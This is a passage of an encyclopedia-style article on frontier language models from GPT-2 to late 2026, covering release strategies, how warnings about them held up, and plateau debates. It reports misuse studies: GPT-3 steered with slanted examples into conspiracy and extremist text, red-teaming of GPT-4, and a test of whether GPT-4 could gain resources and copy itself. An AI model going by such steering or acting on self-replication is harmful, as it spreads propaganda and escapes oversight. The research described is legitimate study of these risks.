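# Frontier language models since GPT-2: whether they were as dangerous as warned, and whether progress has plateaued

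## Background: the models, how they are released, and what is in dispute

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write, answer questions, program and operate software. Frontier models are those among the most capable at a given time. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back its largest version because it feared misuse. Since then, developers and outside researchers have warned that new models could do serious harm, and critics have replied that these warnings are exaggerated. People also disagree about whether making models larger still brings gains worth the money, and whether the rush to release products pulls laboratories away from research. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, twelve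 of them in the six weeks to 18 November.

### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute a probability for every token that might follow the text so far. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training runs the model on passages of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The weights store everything the model learns, so anyone with the weights file and the necessary hardware can run or alter the model without asking its developer.

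GPT-2's largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of text, so doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text quadruples the computation.

The first and broadest phase of training is pretraining, and a single number tracks it. For each token in a text that the model has not seen before, take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, flip the sign, and average over all N tokens:

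L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

This is the model's prediction error, also called loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Developers mostly kept their figures private until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed the metric as a common measure for the industry. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scores about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the scores use the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

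In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a program, and a checker, a test suite or a human judge scores the attempt. Training then strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. Laboratories use this to turn a model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions. They also use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. Reasoning models need more inference compute, which is the computation used each time somebody runs a trained model.

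Pachocki thinks the later methods mostly make use of intelligence that the model already gained in pretraining. He also concedes that his yardstick, prediction error, has a limit. As Mint's *Explained* describes, step-by-step reasoning drastically raises a model's abilities but does not lower its prediction error. Much of the argument about plateaus depends on that fact.

### Ways of releasing a model

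"Releasing" a model can mean anything from letting the public use it through a web page to permanently giving out its weights. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and examined what the developer can still control at each level.

Under the most closed approach, nobody outside the developer can use or study the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher. The next most closed is staged release, in which the developer makes a model available in steps and watches for misuse between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months. A developer can also release a model to one group of users at a time, starting with trusted ones.

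Developers can also keep a model on their own servers and offer access through a hosted product such as ChatGPT, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API. In both cases the developer keeps the weights, so it can log and limit use, tighten the filters, cut off an account or withdraw the model. This gives the developer considerable control, but attackers can still do some damage with queries alone.

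Once people can download the weights, the developer loses most of its control over the model. Users can weaken or remove the safety controls, and the developer has trouble even tracking misuse. The main barrier left is the cost of hardware big enough to run the model. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, as with the BLOOM research group's multilingual model.

A developer also has to decide who gets access. Limiting a model to approved partners works well when it runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can revoke access. It works badly when partners download the weights, because any of them can pass the file on and nobody can recall the copies. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to host the model first and publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them twelve days in.

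Solaiman gives equal weight to the drawbacks of control, which are that tighter releases concentrate power in a few rich companies and let outsiders check less. The second drawback affects the dispute over warnings, because a developer that takes its own warning seriously will restrict the model, which makes the warning harder to verify. When Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a friend who specializes in security in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* The friend found the claims overhyped and, worse, impossible for outsiders to evaluate.

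### From GPT-2 to November 2026

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry first tried withholding a model, then settled on testing and securing models before a general release, and in 2026 partly returned to withholding. The newest entries below are based on OpenAI's own classifications and on TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup whose dates and terms of access come from the vendors.

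| Model | Date | Developer | Form of release | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | OpenAI | Staged by size, ending with the full weights | Convincing fake news |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI | API | Disinformation, spam, phishing |
| LLaMA | 2023 | Meta | Downloadable weights | Users can strip out safety controls |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | Paid access | Open letter sought a pause on anything stronger |
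| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Anthropic | Restricted partners | Finds and exploits software flaws unaided |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Paid access, added safeguards | First OpenAI model at "Critical" for hacking |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Verified organisations only | Hacking and biology, with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | Paid access, stricter safeguards | "Critical" for hacking, "High" for biology and self-improvement |

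"Critical" and "High" are levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scale of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that reaching the hacking threshold means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. "High" for self-improvement is a milder claim. According to OpenAI, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), it means the model speeds up AI research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer.

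By late 2026 developers were offering different versions of their models to different users, as well as withholding some models. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can pay to use, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has different safeguards. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers with protections that it says also block some legitimate security research, and it keeps a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. TecAdmin's list, which ends with Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, includes eight models from that month, none with downloadable weights.

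### Four tests of a warning

Whether a model was "as dangerous as warned" depends on the warning, and people who argue about it often have different warnings in mind. Specifying a warning means stating which harm it predicted, from which model, by when, and on what condition.

To be checkable, a warning must first name a specific harm, such as "a flood of machine-written fake news" rather than "misuse". The harm must also exceed what people could already do with search engines, cheap labour and older software. Researchers call this margin uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Warnings that predict an ability also need to be distinguished from those that predict damage. OpenAI's "Critical" label is about an ability, which testers can examine in a laboratory before anyone is harmed, so the label could be accurate even in a year when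 nobody used the model to attack anything.

What Mythos Preview can do seven years later supports a warning about GPT-2 only if the warning was about where the technology was heading. Some warnings were, and those should be judged as forecasts. But a forecast needs a date, since without one it can never be proved wrong. Pachocki gives a date for part of his forecast. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He is much less specific about the harm. He expects new abilities to appear once prediction error reaches 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure, and says the company does not know what they will be. That may be a good reason for caution, but it is still too vague to test as a prediction.

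Most warnings predict harm if developers release a model freely or without safeguards, and people often forget that condition. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview freely, so a few months without harm afterwards would tell us little about whether the warning was sound. GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and people could see what happened.

None of the four questions is about motive. Marcus repeats the remark that outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and he is probably right, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

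### Three meanings of "plateau"

A plateau is a marked slowing of progress, and the word is useless until one says progress in what.

In the narrowest sense, a plateau would mean that extra computation reduces a model's prediction error by less than it used to. Researchers fit scaling laws, formulas that relate this error to the model's size, data and training computation. OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from the company's own code, look like strong evidence against a plateau. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, found that error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same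 data as confirmation that pretraining has still not plateaued.

He is right about progress over time, but the chart plots error against release date, so it doesn't show returns per unit of computation. If OpenAI used vastly more computation for its 2026 models, error could drop quickly even if each unit reduced it by less than before. The company credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve reflects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small sample.

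More often, people mean the scores of successive models on tests. Two summary measures are common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score per model. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Scores can rise sharply while prediction error barely changes. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's prediction error barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon rose ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Someone who said in 2025 that progress had stalled and someone who said it had never been faster could both have been describing OpenAI accurately,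 if the first was judging by pretraining and the second by time horizon.

Even among test scores, whether progress has sped up depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The answer also depends on which models are counted. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that abilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its earlier pace. The case for a general acceleration relies on models that Anthropic had not released.

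The third meaning is usefulness in work, which is the hardest to measure. Lee observes that the tasks in METR's suite, like those in most tests, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas a job involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement over whether the result was any good. Reliability also matters more in a job. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that the 80% version of METR's chart looks much less dramatic. Scores could keep rising for years with little effect on office work. Usefulness could also rise faster than scores, if a modest gain in reliability makes a model worth using for a task that people had been doing themselves.

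### Why danger and plateau are separate questions

People who doubt that progress is rapid may still fear the models, as Marcus does. He doubts that scaling leads to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly human breadth of ability, and he attributes much of the recent improvement to added tools such as code interpreters and verification. He also suspects that the claims about Mythos are inflated. Yet he wants government oversight of what companies may release, along with an international agency and a treaty, because he thinks a system can do harm without being general or even reliable. Mowshowitz is at least as alarmed, but he thinks progress is accelerating towards AI that improves itself.

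Marcus's position is consistent, because an unreliable model can still be dangerous. A model that cannot follow a film plot may still find a security flaw in a web browser. Rapid progress also does not establish danger, since a model can get much better at spreadsheets without helping anyone to attack a hospital.

The separation is not complete, as the fourth test of a warning shows, because some warnings depend on further progress. If prediction error stopped falling tomorrow, there would be much less reason for Pachocki's worry about what appears at an error of 0.68. The worry about Mythos Preview would remain, because Anthropic has already trained that model.

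## What was warned about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was more hesitant than the headline most people remember when they argue about the model today. Nobody can judge the warning fairly without knowing its wording.

### GPT-2 in February 2019

OpenAI gave the original warning in a blog post of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*. It said it would not release the trained GPT-2 model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

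OpenAI hedged almost every part of its GPT-2 announcement. It called its release decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It also reported that a good sample took a few tries, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on subjects the training data covered heavily, such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

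The press supplied the words "too dangerous to release", which do not appear in that post or in the posts with which OpenAI released the larger versions in August and November. A day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019) attributed the judgement to the developers in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. By November this had become the standard account, as in Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019).

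According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, part of the trouble was an email that OpenAI sent to selected journalists before the announcement. Half of it was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing such models at all. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they weren't sure GPT-2 was safe, but had not meant to present it as known to be dangerous. They were more worried about text generators in general.

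The headline was partly accurate, because a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse is treating it as too risky to release, at least for the moment. But the headline presented an uncertain risk as an established one, and it treated a worry largely about where the technology was going as if it were about one model.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and one of the post's named authors, accused the company of rewriting this history in its later account in a way that made safety concerns look alarmist (Fortune, 2025). He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and said many security experts had thanked it for doing so.

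### Four releases in nine months

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, a first detector |
| August | 774 million | Report on social impacts, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

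Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size. Larger versions write coherent text more reliably, so the company worried more about their misuse. Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions before the public had them, but they were not wholly independent of OpenAI. Under the standard agreement, a partner had to show OpenAI its manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, though only on safety grounds.

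Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' text credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the genuine articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, written in August, reported a wider gap for one group of readers, with 72% finding the generated text credible and 83% the genuine articles.

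Those samples made the model look better than it was, because a human had picked them. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a script filtered the samples instead. In November OpenAI reported the results on a ten-point credibility scale: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers noticed factual mistakes and explained them away. OpenAI treated the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is sensible but limited, because it only compares the full model with a smaller version that the public already had. It doesn't show that the series as a whole gave propagandists nothing new.

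Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) tested whether extremists could adapt the model. They fine-tuned it (gave it a short extra round of training) on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. Each version produced propaganda consistent with its source. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of the output. But it almost never flagged human writing, so if even one or two in every hundred texts from a network of accounts were flagged, that would be a reason to suspect the whole network.

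OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. If 10,000 posts in a million were machine-written and the detector erred 5% of the time in both directions, it would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones. OpenAI thought that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Detection was also easy to evade. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector dropped to 76%.

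The company also monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that talk of misusing GPT-2 followed the press coverage and had declined by mid-May, and that the people involved showed little technical understanding. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no code and no actual misuse. It concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had previously thought. It could not see what states and sophisticated criminals were doing, but it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

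When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The phrase is weaker evidence about the warning than people often take it to be, because the public had only had the smaller versions until then. It shows that those versions did no visible harm in the months they were available.

By then, withholding GPT-2 protected little because others had built similar models. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could, while a student in Munich had built one but decided not to publish it. The engineer Chip Huyen told MIT Technology Review that a staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, except perhaps as a precedent. OpenAI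 still completed the staged release because it wanted to give later developers a full test case.

### GPT-3 and the news-article experiment

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could steer GPT-3 toward a certain writing style by putting a few examples in the prompt, whereas they usually had to fine-tune GPT-2.

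GPT-3's developers tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. They showed the model three earlier news articles as examples, then had it write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines and subheadings from newser.com. Software picked the outputs, so no human could choose the best ones. Around 80 Americans took a quiz that paired each headline with either the human article or the machine's. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Separate groups did the same for smaller models, and one group read text from a deliberately bad model to check that participants were paying attention.

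Participants were right 86% of the time about the bad model's articles, 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% for the full one, where guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude "I don't know" answers. The 95% confidence interval for the full model ran from 49% to 54%, so chance could explain the result. Participants also scored 52% in a second test, which used articles of about 500 words based on Reuters stories. Only 12% of answers about the most deceptive article, on a split in the United Methodist Church, were correct.

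The result is solid evidence about whether people can tell who wrote a short text, but it does not show whether they would believe a false one or act on it. A person can also write a false 200-word story without help. GPT-3 would let a propagandist produce more of them at lower cost, and the quiz did not test volume or cost.

OpenAI's researchers called the result "a concerning milestone" and listed abuses that rely on written text: misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and cover stories that fraudsters invent to win trust. But they had found no case since GPT-2 of low-skilled or mid-skilled attackers successfully deploying a language model. Threat analysts they consulted saw no discernible change in the operations of state-sponsored groups either, and doubted that language models were yet worth a large investment for such groups.

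GPT-3's unreliability limited its appeal to malicious users. A disinformation bot that writes sensible posts 99% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time saves its operator labour, but somebody still needs to read everything, and that limits the size of the operation. The researchers suspected, without giving a date, that developers would "eventually" build successors to GPT-3 that were consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users more.

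### Extremists and propagandists

The CTEC researchers who had tested GPT-2 were more alarmed. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) recalled that adapting GPT-2 to write white supremacist manifestos had taken 10 to 12 hours of training, and the adapted model could write only manifestos. With GPT-3, a few posts in the prompt were enough.

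They demonstrated this with QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly factual answers to plain questions about it, including that there was no evidence for the supposed military insider at its centre. They then put three slanted question-and-answer pairs in front of the same questions, and the model answered as a believer would. It also extended discussion threads from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, with several users speaking in turn, and wrote antisemitic text in Russian from English instructions. The pair reported the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid picking only the best results.

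McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong. They warned about copies of GPT-3 that nobody supervised, and judged "successful and efficient weaponization" of such models likely. The demonstrations support the claim that the model could produce the text, but offer much less support for the claim that the text would radicalise anyone, because McGuffie and Newhouse judged its likely influence themselves and did not test it on readers. Extremist forums also already had plenty of human authors.

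A team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did try to measure influence. For its report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, it gave GPT-3 six tasks that are common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 did best at the simplest, writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It also did well at developing a headline into a story, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, though that test was small. It easily imitated the style of QAnon, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would respond.

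For the remaining jobs, the researchers paired GPT-3 with a human operator and editor. These teams could write credible messages targeting particular religious or racial groups within minutes. Reading five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected also doubled the share of people who opposed sanctions on China. This is the strongest result in the early literature, but the doubling may have started from a small base, and a survey answer doesn't show that someone has changed their mind for long.

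Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the team thought no existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 American election. They did expect human operators to get much more done with GPT-3. They called their results a low-end estimate, since a hostile government would have more money and fewer scruples, and they described the future they feared as plausible but not inevitable. Like OpenAI, they doubted that detecting machine-written text would stop disinformation, and they advised platforms to target the fake accounts that spread it.

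### Harm without a villain

The warnings so far all involve someone who means harm. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) mainly concerns what language models would do in ordinary use. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may then trust it. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's translation software rendered his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

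They also objected to the training data. Developers had begun collecting more text than anyone could examine or document, and the people who wrote it were not representative of humanity. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from the forum site Reddit, choosing links that users had approved, and around two thirds of American Reddit users were men. They argued that a model trained on such text would repeat its prejudices and spread them. They added that training used a great deal of energy, that the environmental harm would fall on people who gained little from the models, and that the push for larger models was drawing research away from more promising approaches to language.

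The warning about bias was about models that already existed, so people could check it without waiting for a successor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had reported that GPT-3 leaned towards male words for 83% of the 388 occupations tested, and that "terrorism" was among the words it most favoured in connection with Islam. These measurements establish a tendency in the text, but how much damage it does depends on where people use the model. A prejudiced sentence matters more in a screening tool for job applicants than in a game.

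### GPT-4 and the spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it has run. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. The risks OpenAI listed included plausible-sounding false statements, harmful advice, bias, disinformation, weapons, privacy, hacking, effects on jobs, and users relying on the model too much. Overreliance can increase as a model becomes more accurate, because people check it less.

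The findings on GPT-4 were mostly moderate. Testers thought it could rival human propagandists in many areas, particularly with a human editor. Access to it alone would not enable anyone to build an unconventional weapon, but it could make the relevant information easier to find than with a search engine. It could explain some software flaws and draft phishing messages, but it was poor at building working attacks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, found in preliminary experiments that early versions could not acquire resources and copy themselves without human help.

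OpenAI was also concerned that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI laboratories and lower safety standards. Safeguards cannot remove that risk, because it comes from the release itself.

Eight days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk, and Gary Marcus. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, and perhaps one day replace humanity. They wanted laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules that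 outside experts would oversee.

The letter's signatories feared what laboratories would build after GPT-4. They were content for GPT-4 itself to stay in use, though many people remember the letter as a warning about it. An uneventful year with GPT-4 therefore could not refute them, and they gave no date by which the danger would arrive.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The Center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the causes and the remedies could all sign. As a result, it contains no mechanism, probability or model. It is a claim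 about priorities, and an outsider can test it only by examining the arguments that individual signatories have made elsewhere.

### The warnings against the four tests

The warnings became larger and harder to check as their focus shifted from the current model to its successors. The evidence was weakest throughout on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can do without it. The early studies tested the model's text or the opinions of people who had just read it. The most useful experiment would have compared propagandists working with and without the model. In the table, "this model" means the model that the warning accompanied or examined.

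| Warning | Harm | Which model | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | This model and successors | No date | OpenAI releases the full model freely |
| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | Misinformation, phishing and other fraud | Mainly successors | "Eventually" | Models become reliable and easy to steer |
| CTEC extremism study, 2020 | Online radicalisation and recruitment on a large scale | Copies of this model | No date | The copies have no safeguards |
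| Georgetown disinformation study, 2021 | Far more propaganda of moderate to high quality | This model and similar ones | No date | A government or group chooses to use them, with human editors |
| *Stochastic Parrots*, 2021 | Bias, misplaced trust, environmental cost | This model and successors | Already under way | Developers keep scaling up on undocumented text |
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Falsehoods, disinformation, some help with weapons and hacking, a race between laboratories | This model, with worse expected from successors | No date | Varies: safeguards reduce misuse but not the race |
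| Pause letter, 2023 | Propaganda, mass job loss, loss of human control | Successors | No date | Laboratories keep racing without shared safety rules |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Human extinction | Successors | No date | Governments and companies give the risk too little priority |

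## The case that the warnings were overstated

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now agrees with the critics about GPT-2. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalled that the company had been nervous about releasing the model's weights because it wasn't sure how they would affect society. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," he wrote. He added that the episode led to OpenAI's current strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them.

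That is a real concession, but it covers only GPT-2. In the same post, Altman warned that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen. In another post that month, quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he called fear and anxiety about AI "justified". Showing that the warnings were overstated in general requires arguments about more than GPT-2.

### Withholding a model that others can rebuild

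Many critics thought withholding GPT-2 was futile. The model was mainly a larger version of one that OpenAI had already published, and the company had described how it worked. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, and perhaps twice as much with trial and error. He assumed that it would take ten times the computation of the earlier model, or 80 graphics processors running for a month.

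Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. A government could easily afford the $100,000 price, but small organisations could not, including some that might have helped to build defences. He also argued that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that it can be done at all, and OpenAI had just shown that publicly.

Students soon tested his estimate. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he trained a full-size model with about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of his own money and free use of Google's specialised chips. His copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had planned to publish it anyway, but other researchers persuaded him that the field needed a habit of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous.

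Two master's students at Brown University did better, although they had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of GROVER, a system that could both write and detect fake news, and trained their model on web pages collected much as GPT-2's were. Its prediction error was similar to GPT-2's on most of the texts they tried. They valued the computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's first figure. They published the weights because they reasoned that plenty of others could do the same, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from similar models. Vanya Cohen, one of the students, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that OpenAI was slowing work on countermeasures more than it was slowing replication.

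OpenAI conceded much of this. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had written that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated groups could reproduce the results whatever the company decided.

Still, there was a delay of about six months before anyone publicly released a full-size model. In August OpenAI said nobody had done so, though several groups had built one, and the Brown students published theirs only later that month. Howard had expected a delay of at least a couple of months, and he thought the extra time was worth having. Security researchers who find a flaw similarly warn the people affected before they publish the details.

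AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown replication as evidence that a malicious group with the same skills could have built GPT-2 before defenders were ready. Withholding a model does less good if it is easy to copy, but the model is no less dangerous. Chip Huyen judged that the staged release might be useful only as a precedent, which seems about right.

The futility argument is much weaker for an expensive model, at least at first. No pair of students could have trained Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but training costs fall. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom the programmer Simon Willison quoted in January 2026, estimated that training GPT-2 had become 600 times cheaper in seven years, or about 2.5 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a copy of a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million five years later. Withholding such a model would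 give defenders some years, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how they use the time.

### What a company gains from a frightening product

Howard reported that within a day of the GPT-2 announcement, many academics were saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it for publicity. He thought they were missing the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought, but also wrote that comparing an earlier text-writing program with GPT-2 was like comparing a dripping tap with Niagara Falls.

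In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, called criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into dangers "criti-hype". Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Meta's chief executive keeps selling to investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating the company's sales pitch as a criticism. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay, and Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to talk of an AI apocalypse.

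Vinsel was writing about critics, but AI companies often make the frightening claims themselves. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes the journalist Brian Phillips, who observed that the industry had previously called a product too dangerous to release, and that Ford does not launch a pickup truck by scaring people about it. The suggestion is that a hedge fund will pay well for software that could supposedly destroy the world. In April 2026, Altman similarly accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, but Anthropic is a competitor, and by September OpenAI had rated its own GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking.

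The theory fits some cases better than others. OpenAI had no commercial product to sell in February 2019, though it did need money and recruits. Anthropic had paying customers in 2026 and gave up general sales of Mythos Preview for a time. An outsider could see that decision as a sacrifice or as a very good launch, since Anthropic also gained enormous publicity and, The Decoder reports, approved partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out.

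It is also unclear which fear sells AI. The sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told KQED that AI hype depends on the fear of missing out. Managers worry that competitors will leave them behind. If that is why companies buy AI, talk of human extinction is an indirect way to sell it to them.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' behaviour "doom trolling" and wants them to stop. He argues that they could build very useful products without any fear of catastrophe, and that they should explain the benefits, justify the costs and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. But a company also profits from assuring people that its product is safe, so anyone who distrusts its warnings because they are profitable should distrust its reassurances too.

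### Present harms and rules for competitors

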